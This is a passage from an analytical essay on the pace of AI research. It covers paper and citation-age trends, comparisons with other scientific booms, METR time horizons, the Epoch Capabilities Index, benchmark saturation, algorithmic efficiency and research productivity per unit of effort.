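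AI has also grown at the expense of other subfields of computer science. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) report in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to more than 55% in 2025. They tracked 3.7 million computer scientists and found about 919,000 moves between subfields, 54% of which were into AI.

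Reviewers have struggled to keep up. Conference reviewers usually rate their confidence in their own judgement. Lu and colleagues found that average confidence fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale across 73,089 reviews from 2017 to 2025. They suggest that many reviewers are newcomers and that many others receive papers outside their expertise. Confidence fell outside AI too, so AI's growth may not be the only cause. Still, the 12,026 papers from 2024 probably contain less than ten times as much reliable work as the 1,206 papers from 2014.

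### The age of what researchers cite

Citation age is the number of years between a paper's publication and that of a work it cites. If researchers in a field cite only recent work, it may be because new results have made older ones obsolete, which would be a sign of a fast-moving field.

Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, calculated the ages of the works cited in about 300,000 arXiv papers from 2013 to 2022. The papers came from 15 fields, four of them in AI. The mean citation age in those four fell from above 12 years to below 7. In partial differential equations, a branch of mathematics, it rose from 14.9 years to 17.2.

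| Field | Mean citation age in 2013 (years) | In 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence (arXiv's own category) | 17.6 | 7.2 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| Language processing | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Computer networking | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Cryptography and security | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| Algorithms | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| Particle physics (theory) | 10.3 | 13.7 |
| Partial differential equations | 14.9 | 17.2 |

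The age of the work that AI researchers cite is less unusual than how much that age has changed. In 2013 computer networking researchers already cited younger work than researchers in any of the four AI fields, and in 2022 they were about level with them. Nobody takes this as a sign that networking is close to completion. *Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024), which sampled papers from a much larger database covering 1980 to 2023, also found that AI's citation ages were ordinary over the whole period. The mean was 9.4 years in language processing and 9.6 in machine learning, compared with about 9.5 in both medicine and engineering.

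The figure of 17.6 years for arXiv's own AI category in 2013 is probably a dating error. That year, the organisers of a conference on uncertainty in AI uploaded its old proceedings, which went back to the 1980s. Decades-old papers, with even older references, would then have counted as new. The drop in the category's papers from 1,383 in 2013 to 663 in 2014 fits this explanation. The mean for the other three categories still fell substantially, from 10.5 years to 6.6.

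Nguyen and Eger found that the age of citations fell by a similar proportion when they counted only those that a program had classified as highly influential on the citing paper, so padding reference lists with recent papers does not fully explain the fall. The timing also points to a real change in the field. Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023), in *Forgotten Knowledge*, studied about 71,500 language-processing papers and found that from 1990 to 2014 the papers cited steadily older work, a trend that reversed just as deep learning was taking over the field.

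There is little evidence about citation ages since 2022. Nguyen and Eger expected the boom in language models after ChatGPT to lower them further in 2023, but they also thought the decline might soon stop, because the mean age in the four AI fields had changed little since 2020.

Later figures will also be harder to interpret, because many researchers now use language models when they write. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that the models tend to suggest older works than human authors cite, even among works published early enough to be in the models' training data. If researchers accept these suggestions, citation ages could rise even if the field has not slowed.

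### What growth alone does to citation age

A simpler explanation for AI's low citation age is that most AI papers are new. As Traag recounts in *Citation models and research evaluation* (2022), the librarian Maurice Line pointed out in 1970 that readers who picked papers at random from a growing literature would mostly pick recent ones, because there are more of them.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that the number of papers published each year grows at a constant rate *g*, and that authors are equally likely to cite any earlier paper. For every paper published this year, researchers published *e*^(−*ga*) papers *a* years ago. The mean age of a cited paper is therefore

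∫ *a e*^(−*ga*) d*a* ÷ ∫ *e*^(−*ga*) d*a* = (1/*g*²) ÷ (1/*g*) = 1/*g*,

where both integrals run from zero to infinity. If the number of papers doubles every *T* years, *g* is ln 2/*T*. A literature that doubles every 2 years then has a mean citation age of 2.9 years, and one that doubles every 15 years has a mean of 21.6. Authors in the two fields could have identical habits and still differ by almost 19 years.

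The formula also implies that the mean citation age stays constant under steady growth, however fast, and falls only when growth speeds up, as it did in AI in the 2010s. In Nguyen and Eger's data, the number of AI papers grew by about 51% a year from 2014 to 2019 but by only 18% a year from 2019 to 2022, and the citation age stopped falling after 2021.

Nguyen and Eger also published yearly paper counts, so we can compare each field's actual citation age with the age its growth would produce.

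| Field | Doubling time of papers, 2014 to 2022 (years) | Citation age from growth alone, 1/*g* | Actual mean in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI fields together | 2.2 | 3.1 | 6.7 |
| Cryptography and security | 3.3 | 4.8 | 7.6 |
| Partial differential equations | 11.8 | 17.0 | 17.2 |
| Algorithms | 12.2 | 17.5 | 14.2 |
| Computer networking | 12.3 | 17.8 | 6.8 |
| Particle physics (theory) | 49 | 71 | 13.7 |

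Researchers in networking and AI cite work of about the same age, but apparently for different reasons. Networking has grown slowly, so its researchers must strongly prefer recent papers. AI researchers cite work about twice as old as they would if they chose evenly from a literature growing as fast as theirs, so the age of their citations is no evidence that they discard old results unusually fast.

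This comparison is rough. Some of AI's growth on arXiv came from researchers who used to publish elsewhere, although the growth in conference papers still gives an expected age of only 4.3 years. AI researchers also cite statistics and mathematics, which have grown more slowly. The assumption of even citation fails badly for particle physics, where it gives a figure of 71 years, because hardly any physicist pays as much attention to a paper from the 1950s as to one from last year.

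Line proposed a correction that compares how quickly citations and the supply of papers fall with age, without assuming that citations are spread evenly across papers. In Traag's example, a literature that grows by 5% a year has a median citation age of 7 years, but after the correction its papers stay in use for almost 14. In the AI fields, the median in 2022 was 3 or 4 years, which in Line's model means that citations fall by 16% to 21% with each further year back. The number of available papers falls faster, by 27%, so the average older paper gets slightly more citations than the average newer one. The growth of the literature is therefore enough to explain the whole decline in citations with age, without any obsolescence.

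Other fields show the same effect. In *Attention decay in science*, Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues (2015) tracked how citations to papers in physics, chemistry, medicine and biology declined after publication. The decline became faster over the decades when they measured time in years, but its rate was about the same in every period when they measured time by the number of papers published. Redner found a related distortion in a leading group of physics journals, reported in *Citation Statistics from 110 Years of Physical Review*. Citations seemed to fall almost exponentially with age, but the decline was much more gradual after he adjusted for how few papers the journals had published in earlier years.

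Nguyen and Eger favour this kind of explanation for AI. They note that submissions to the main language-processing conference grew fivefold between 2013 and 2022, so there are now about as many papers in one year as there would have been in five at the 2013 rate. Wahle and colleagues disagree. They found that the tendency of language-processing papers to cite older work had fallen by 12.8% since its peak in 2015, and that most of the fall remained after they adjusted for the number of papers.

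Wahle and colleagues' adjustment cannot show whether citing habits changed, because it divides the citation age by the logarithm of the number of papers. The expected age depends on how fast a literature grows, not on how large it is. If a literature grows steadily at 10% a year and its papers cite all earlier papers equally often, the mean citation age stays at ten years while the logarithm of the volume keeps rising. The adjusted figure would therefore fall every year even if nobody had changed how they cite. Wahle and colleagues offer other plausible causes, such as reviewers who prefer recent references and websites that make new papers available at once, but they did not measure how much each contributes.

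Citation age is therefore mostly another way of counting papers. People who use both the large number of AI papers and the recency of their references as evidence of AI's speed are largely counting the same thing twice.

### Other fields in their own booms

Comparing AI in a boom with other fields in ordinary years exaggerates how unusual AI is. One of Nguyen and Eger's other fields, the biology of populations and evolution, also had a boom during the period they studied. The field includes mathematical models of epidemics, and its researchers posted 999 papers in 2020, up from 390 the year before, almost certainly because of COVID-19. The mean citation age fell from 15.2 years to 11.7, and the median fell from 10 to 5. None of the AI fields had as steep a fall in the mean in a single year, leaving aside the doubtful AI figure for 2013.

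By 2022 the field was back to 426 papers and a mean of 14.6 years. The boom had temporarily added many papers on a new virus, which could cite little that was older than the virus itself, and the rest of the field seems to have carried on much as before. AI's boom has lasted far longer, so the length of its growth is more unusual than how sharply its citations changed.

The COVID-19 boom also produced effective vaccines within a year of the first genetic sequence of the virus. But the messenger RNA vaccines used methods that researchers had been developing for about three decades, so counting from 2020 would greatly understate how long those vaccines took to develop.

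The discovery of high-temperature superconductors in 1986 set off a similar rush. At a meeting of American physicists in March 1987, about 50 speakers presented new results in a session that lasted until after three in the morning. The record temperature for superconductivity had stood at 23 degrees above absolute zero since 1973. It rose to about 93 degrees in early 1987 and 125 in 1988, then took five more years to reach about 134. Physicists still have neither a practical room-temperature superconductor nor an agreed theory of high-temperature superconductivity. At the pace of 1986 to 1988, superconductors would have worked at room temperature by the early 1990s.

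This case is an awkward precedent for arguing that fast research will finish soon, because the field really did move fast. Physicists had found a new class of materials and quickly tried the obvious variations, but the problems that remained were harder. AI's current pace would support a forecast of early completion only if AI's remaining problems resemble the ones researchers have been solving.

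### Rapid-discovery science

The sociologist Randall Collins argued in *Why the social sciences won't become high-consensus, rapid-discovery science* (1994) that the natural sciences have a fast-moving research front because their researchers largely agree on what to study and how, and because they have "genealogies" of research technology, in which one piece of equipment leads to the next. For example, physicists developed the vacuum pump into tubes that could carry an electric current through thin gas, and experiments with these tubes led to the discovery of X-rays and the electron. Scientists in such a field can accept a recent result and build on it, whereas Collins thought that most social scientists keep contesting earlier work.

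Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field*, tested whether natural language processing had become a science of this kind. They reasoned that researchers who share a consensus have less need to defend their approach, so they should use fewer of their citations to position their work or compare it with other people's. If the field has a genealogy of methods, researchers should also increasingly use the same earlier papers and compare their results against the same ones.

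Jurgens and colleagues asked trained readers to label 1,969 citations by purpose, such as giving background, using a method or drawing a contrast. They then trained a program on these labels and some older ones, and applied it to about 134,000 citations in nearly forty years of papers. Both predictions held. The share of citations that made comparisons fell steeply, with a correlation of −0.90 between share and year. Authors also concentrated their comparisons on fewer works. In 1991, authors writing about parsing, the analysis of sentence structure, compared their results with a scattered group of papers, none of which received more than three such citations that year. By 2000, most authors writing about parsing compared their results with the same small group of papers.

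The program made many mistakes, scoring 0.59 out of 1 at identifying a citation's purpose, compared with 0.37 for the best earlier method the researchers could reproduce. Random errors would not create a trend, but the program might have misread older papers differently from newer ones because authors' style changed over forty years. Conference rules also affected the result, as the share of positioning citations rose for a while around 2010, when conferences stopped limiting the length of reference lists.

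Even so, the conclusion is plausible, because language-processing researchers adopted shared datasets and tests in the 1990s. Two teams that disagree about how language works can still agree on which program makes fewer errors on the same sentences. This consensus about how to judge success resembles the shared framework that Kuhn considered the mark of a mature field.

If AI is a rapid-discovery science, it has caught up with the natural sciences but not overtaken them. Collins meant the term to cover physics and chemistry over several centuries, including most of the sciences in the table of settled theories. Several of those took about half a century to settle despite being rapid-discovery sciences. The finding by Jurgens and colleagues therefore makes AI look more comparable to these sciences, which supports the slow argument more than the fast one.

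### How quickly ideas turn over

Lu and colleagues made one of the largest attempts to measure ideas instead of papers or citations. They used the abstracts of 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and treated each distinct noun as an idea. A noun counts as established in a given year if it appears in at least ten papers that year and at least ten the next. It counts as a new idea in the first year it is established, and as dead after three consecutive years in which it isn't. A dead idea can become established again.

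The share of ideas in AI research that were new rose sharply after 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet made deep learning popular. It rose again after 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The share declined after each rise. AI's lead over the rest of computer science in producing new ideas widened with each rise, while other subfields fell below their pre-2012 rate.

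Lu and colleagues then borrowed the concept of carrying capacity from ecology, where it means the number of animals a habitat can support. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the number of ideas in use during each wave. Each breakthrough raised the curve's ceiling, but the number of ideas later fell below it. This drop was modest after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer, and they see signs that another has already begun in the wave that followed ChatGPT in 2022. They conclude that the waves are saturating earlier and declining more sharply.

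They also measured how narrowly computer scientists concentrate their attention. For each abstract, they picked the ten words that best distinguish it from other abstracts, then calculated a Gini coefficient for each year. The coefficient is 0 if every keyword is equally common and close to 1 if a single keyword accounts for nearly all uses. It was flat from 1990 to 2017, even through the rise of the web and the start of deep learning, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years.

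Some of this narrowing comes from AI's growth. When one subfield expands from 40% of the papers to 55%, its vocabulary becomes more common across the whole field, even if its researchers work on as many different topics as before. The Gini coefficient for all of computer science cannot distinguish this effect from narrowing within AI.

A bigger problem is that nouns may be a poor substitute for ideas. "Attention" and "transformer" name the two most important ideas in the 2017 paper, but computer scientists had used both nouns for decades, so the method would not count either as new. Conversely, an invented product name can count as a new noun even if the product contains no new idea. Lu and colleagues report similar results when they count phrases instead of single nouns. Counting phrases helps with an expression like "language model", but not with old words that get new meanings or old methods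 that get new names. The threshold of ten papers is also easier to reach in a larger literature, so some minor terms from recent years would not have qualified in 1995.

The evidence since 2022 is especially limited, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. They need data from the following year to decide whether an idea is established, and their data end in 2025, so 2023 and 2024 are the only years after 2022 that they can classify fully. An idea also has to be missing for three years before it counts as dead, so deaths in this period are hard to date.

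The claim that cycles are getting shorter rests on only three breakthroughs, which Lu and colleagues chose themselves. These came exactly five years apart, in 2012, 2017 and 2022, so the intervals between them have not shrunk, though the waves may be saturating faster. Lu and colleagues also argue that each breakthrough uses up the variety that the next one needs. If so, the effect has not yet been strong enough to prevent the next one. The Transformer came after the supposed exhaustion that followed AlexNet, and the most capable generation of AI so far came after the Transformer's wave.

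### New ideas in crowded fields

Older evidence suggests that a field's growth can make it harder for new ideas to succeed. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When researchers in a subject published more papers a year, they gave a larger share of their citations to papers that were already famous. The list of the most-cited papers changed less from year to year, and a new paper had a smaller chance of ever joining it.

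Chu and Evans suggest that this happens because nobody can read everything. In a small field, researchers notice an unfamiliar paper, discuss it and gradually spread its ideas. When thousands of papers appear each month, researchers rely on the well-known ones, and authors have to relate their own work to those for readers to understand it quickly. Doubling the number of papers could then slow the replacement of a field's central ideas. James Evans also co-authored Lu's study, so the two studies are not fully independent, although they used different methods.

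AI's young references are compatible with this finding if the canon itself is young. A field with a fixed canon should cite increasingly old work, but the Transformer paper was only five years old in 2022. If AI researchers still regard it as their central reference in 2032, it will by then raise their average citation age.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this argument to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that the number of AI papers has been doubling in under two years, but question whether this is progress. In their view, AI researchers have always herded around popular ideas and explored unfashionable ones too little. Their main example is neural networks, which most of the field neglected for decades before 2012. They suspect something similar may be happening now, because the Transformer has dominated AI for most of a decade despite its known limitations.

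The history of neural networks supports their view of herding, but it also shows why herding is hard to judge at the time. In the 1990s, researchers had good reason to avoid neural networks, because other methods often worked better on the computers and data then available. Today's researchers could likewise be right to concentrate on Transformers. How much harm herding does depends on how good the neglected alternatives are, which nobody knows until somebody has tried them.

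Another group of researchers has tried to measure whether papers still overturn earlier work. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, used an index based on what later authors cite. If a paper replaces the work it built on, later authors should cite it without citing its references. If it merely adds to that work, they should cite both. The index is

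(*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*),

where *F* is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, *B* is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and *R* is the number that cite only its references. With *F* = 8, *B* = 2 and *R* = 10, the index is 0.3. Park and colleagues applied it to 45 million papers and found that the average had fallen by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad area of science.

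Holst and colleagues (2024) argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that much of this decline comes from missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't count later citations to them, so *B* and *R* are both zero and the paper gets the highest possible score of 1. Such gaps are more common for older papers, which makes early science look more disruptive than it was. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, the decline largely disappeared. Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that a decline remains after they account for the missing references.

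Longer reference lists also distort the index. A modern paper with 50 references gives later authors many more chances to cite one of them than an old paper with 10, which lowers its index even if it is just as original. Until researchers agree on how to correct for this and for the missing references, the index is weak evidence that science has slowed. It is also weak evidence about AI, since Park and colleagues measured the decline across all of science, over a period that ended before deep learning became dominant.

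Even a perfect count of discarded ideas would not measure progress. In December 2015, two teams at the particle physics laboratory CERN reported a faint signal that might have come from an unknown particle. Over the next eight months, theorists wrote roughly 500 papers to explain it, proposing and abandoning ideas as they went. The signal vanished when the teams collected more data, so there had been nothing to explain. Yet this area of physics was moving fast by any count of papers or new ideas.

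Biologists finished working out the genetic code 13 years after the discovery of the double helix. During that time, those working on the code kept one central idea and concentrated on a single question.

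## How fast AI performance improves, and at what cost in effort

Researchers measure whether AI systems are improving by giving successive systems the same tests. The results are a closer measure of *v*, the rate at which a field does the work its goal requires, than counts of papers, citations and new ideas, which cannot measure whether systems are improving. Each test covers only some of the required work.

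### The length of tasks AI can complete

The most widely quoted trend comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a system completes 50% of the time. A system with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes.

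METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays specialists to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length. It then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. On such a curve, the chance that the system completes a task of length *t* is

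1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *h* is the time horizon and *β* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 16 hours and *β* is 1, the system completes half of 16-hour tasks and 80% of 4-hour tasks, so its horizon at 80% reliability is a quarter as long.

A horizon is an average over very uneven results. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

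METR's original paper found that the time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which multiplies it by 3.3 a year. More recent models improved faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's revised figures, puts the doubling time for models from 2024 onwards at about 3.5 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* reports that METR's own fits, with data up to April 2026, gave doubling times of 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

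By May 2026 the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best systems. That month METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the chart in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to a second-hand account in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

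The models did much worse on the new tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. If all the human times are wrong by the same proportion, every horizon changes by that proportion and the doubling time stays the same. A proportional error that grew with task length would change the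 doubling time, for example if METR had given the hardest tasks to the best people. Testing for this would require more data.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often AI agents succeed at tasks from OpenAI researchers' own work. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes to just over two hours, doubling every five months. But the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. These horizons are rough estimates, because the fit uses two points for each month and the 80% horizons fall outside the range of the data.

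In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes and Google's at 9. He calculates that estimates based on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and he thinks the gap is growing. He is right that the benchmark figures greatly overstate what AI does reliably at work. Whether AI is also improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks depends on the success rate one chooses. OpenAI's figures may also understate the improvement, because its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models got better, a caveat from the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

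### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines nearly 40 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This makes it possible to compare systems that never took the same tests. The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each system an ability *θ* and each benchmark a difficulty *b* and a steepness *a*, and chooses the values for which

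1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

best matches the actual scores. The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and any other two numbers would have fitted the data equally well.

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and reached 162.5 in June 2026. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the rate has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

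The index has no fixed maximum, but its scores become less certain as systems approach the top scores on the benchmarks it uses. Epoch's 90% interval for the June model runs from 159.3 to 165.8. Some of that width comes from the choice of scale, because uncertainty grows with distance from the two models whose scores are fixed.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The fourth, an index based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems, rose at a steady rate. That test gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch notes that the three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by automatic trial and error.

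The pace may have increased again in at least one company. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and found that the company's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR attributed most of the increase to the use of AI in research. It also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Outsiders cannot properly check the finding because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

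Naam thinks much of the increase came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and Epoch's public scores partly support him. The score of Anthropic's best model rose 12.5 points, from 150.0 in November 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026. The best model from any company scored 153.1 in November, so about a quarter of Anthropic's gain was catching up.

### How long hard tests last

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer rank them. The date when a system first matched the human score is easier to determine and usually somewhat earlier.

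| Benchmark | What it tests | Launch | First system to match people | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Reading handwritten digits | 1998 | About 2012 | 14 years |
| ImageNet challenge | Labelling photographs | 2010 | 2015 | 5 years |
| GLUE | Understanding sentences | April 2018 | June 2019 | 14 months |
| SuperGLUE | Harder language problems | May 2019 | January 2021 | 20 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | November 2023 | September 2024 | 10 months |

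Similarly, METR's first set of tasks appeared in March 2025, and 14 months later even an enlarged set could not measure the best model properly.

These times have fallen so much partly because AI has improved faster, but the table makes the change look larger than it was. The human scores are not comparable, since ImageNet's came mainly from one researcher who had trained himself to label the pictures. Developers also learned to target prominent benchmarks.

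How long a benchmark lasts also depends on how much its questions vary in difficulty. On the curve that Epoch uses, a score rises from 10% to 90% as ability rises by 4.4/*a*, where *a* sets the steepness of the curve. If most of the questions are about equally hard, *a* is large, so a small gain in ability takes a system from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them. If going from 10% to 90% took 14 ECI points, a benchmark would last a year at the current rate of improvement, and two years and four months at the rate before reasoning models. A benchmark with a narrower range of difficulty would not last long even if AI were improving slowly.

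### Computation needed for the same result

Researchers can also measure how much less computation they need to train a system to a given standard than a year earlier. This measure, called algorithmic efficiency, separates improvements in method from growth in computing power.

Ho and colleagues made the standard estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Using more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, they found that the computation required for a given score halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the required computation fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. More recently, Epoch AI used the framework behind its index to estimate that it falls by a factor of about six each year.

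The estimates differ because researchers have to infer what an old method would have achieved with modern amounts of computation, and hardly anyone has run old methods at that scale. In most of the data, newer methods and larger computers also arrived together, so a statistical model can attribute much of the gain to either.

### Improvement rates of other technologies

Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, sorted 97% of US patents into 1,757 areas of technology and estimated how fast each was improving. The estimates ranged from 1.9% a year for mechanical removal of hair and wrinkles to 228.8% for software that manages computer networks, and most of the fastest-improving areas were software. They inferred each rate from how central the area's patents were in the network of patent citations, rather than from measured performance.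 They had tested this method earlier on technologies with known rates.

If 228.8% is ordinary annual growth, performance multiplies by 3.3 each year, the same rate as METR's seven-month doubling time. The match is a coincidence, but it suggests that we should compare AI with other software before calling its pace unprecedented.

Performance records for particular technologies give a more direct comparison.

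| Technology | What improves | Period | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | Watts of capacity per dollar | 1976–2019 | 1.14 |
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | Since 1971 | 1.4 |
| Genome sequencing | Genomes per dollar | 2001–2022 | 1.8 |
| Genome sequencing, fastest years | Genomes per dollar | 2007–2012 | 5 |
| Language-model training | Same result per unit of computation | 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
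| AI time horizon | Length of task, in human time | 2019–2025 | 3.3 |
| AI time horizon, recent models | Length of task, in human time | Since 2024 | About 10 |

The rows for solar panels and genome sequencing both show how much of a fixed product a dollar buys. Algorithmic efficiency is a similar measure, with computation in place of dollars. By that measure, AI has improved much faster than solar panels or chips, but more slowly than sequencing did in its best years. The cost of reading a human genome fell from about $7 million in late 2007 to under $8,000 in early 2012, as laboratories adopted machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. Progress then slowed, and from 2015 to 2022 a dollar bought only about 14% more sequencing each year.

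METR's time horizon does not belong on the same scale, because its hours measure how difficult tasks are. Two solar panels produce twice the energy of one, but a system with a two-hour horizon does not do twice the work of a system with a one-hour horizon. Nobody knows whether going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks is as large an improvement as going from one-week tasks to two-week tasks. A tenfold yearly rise is evidence of fast progress, but it does not show that AI is improving twice as fast as sequencing did at its peak.

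ECI points cannot go in the table because the scale has no true zero. The rise from 150 to 162.5 is therefore not an 8% improvement.

### Sudden jumps

Some technologies jump ahead of their past trend. AI Impacts looked for these jumps, or discontinuities, in 37 technological trends and published its findings in 2020. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain, and counted jumps of at least 10 years as substantial. For example, if a record had been rising by 2 units a year and one invention raised it by 50 units more than expected, the jump was worth 25 years.

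AI Impacts found ten events that each clearly amounted to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The first nuclear weapons represented several thousand years of such progress in the energy explosives release for their weight. The ceramic discovered in 1987 that superconducts at 93 degrees above absolute zero represented about 140 years. Because AI Impacts looked for trends in which jumps seemed likely, these counts overstate how common large jumps are.

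No AI advance qualified. AlexNet, in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in image recognition. Chess programs made their largest jump in 2008, equal to about four years of progress.

The arrival of reasoning models would not qualify either. Epoch's trend line for these models began in September 2024, about 4.7 points above the line for other models. That line had been rising by 6.4 points a year, so the jump equaled about nine months of progress at that rate.

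This definition is much harder for a fast-moving technology to meet. Ten years of progress at METR's original rate would make the time horizon more than 100,000 times as long. An AI system could fall far short of a jump that size and still surprise everyone who works on it. The study is therefore better evidence that AI's past progress was continuous than that its future progress will be gradual.

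### Progress per unit of effort

A field can also move fast because it uses more people, money and machines. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, defines research productivity as the growth rate of output divided by research effort. It measures effort by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

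Computer chips are their best-known example. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by 2014 the semiconductor industry needed 18 times as much research effort to keep up that rate. Research productivity had therefore fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level, a decline of nearly 7% a year that transistor counts alone don't show.

Effort has grown faster in AI than it ever did in chips, though how much faster depends on the measure. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train notable models had grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. Cottier and colleagues found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. There is no good count of AI researchers, but the number of papers at the leading conferences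 grew by about 26% a year from 2014 to 2024.

If the ECI rises by the same number of points every year, each measure of effort implies a different fall in productivity.

| Measure of effort | Yearly growth | Points per unit of effort, compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 4.5-fold | 22% |
| Cost of a large training run | 2.4-fold | 42% |
| Conference papers | 1.26-fold | 79% |

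All three falls are much steeper than the 7% for chips, but they cover only years of steady progress, and the index sped up in 2024. If the yearly gain doubled then, the increase would have offset most of one year's growth in costs, or more than two years' growth in papers.

Research effort is becoming harder to measure because researchers now delegate work to AI agents. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, and the top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. Under Bloom's method, this spending would count as a very large number of extra researchers.

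Higher spending may also account for some of the recent acceleration. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR was confident that training computation at Anthropic had not grown faster than before. Both could be right, since Anthropic also pays for staff, data and experiments, but outsiders cannot tell without the figures Anthropic removed.

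### Scale and new ideas

Ho and colleagues estimated how much of the improvement in language modelling from 2012 to 2023 came from larger scale and how much from better methods. Some gains needed both, so they divided these by averaging over the possible orders of adding the causes. By this estimate, scale accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement, and new methods for the rest.

The earlier work implied that better methods had made training about 22,000 times as efficient over those 11 years. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations by removing them from small models one at a time, and found that they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. The team estimated from other published results that the innovations it had not tested added less than another tenfold. Multiplied together, these gains come to less than 100-fold, which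 leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

Most of the missing efficiency came from the Transformer, and it appeared only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, with increasing amounts of computation. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the amounts of computation used in 2017 gave a factor of about 77, close to the 60 that Ho and colleagues had attributed to the Transformer. Most of the other innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested helped about equally at every scale.

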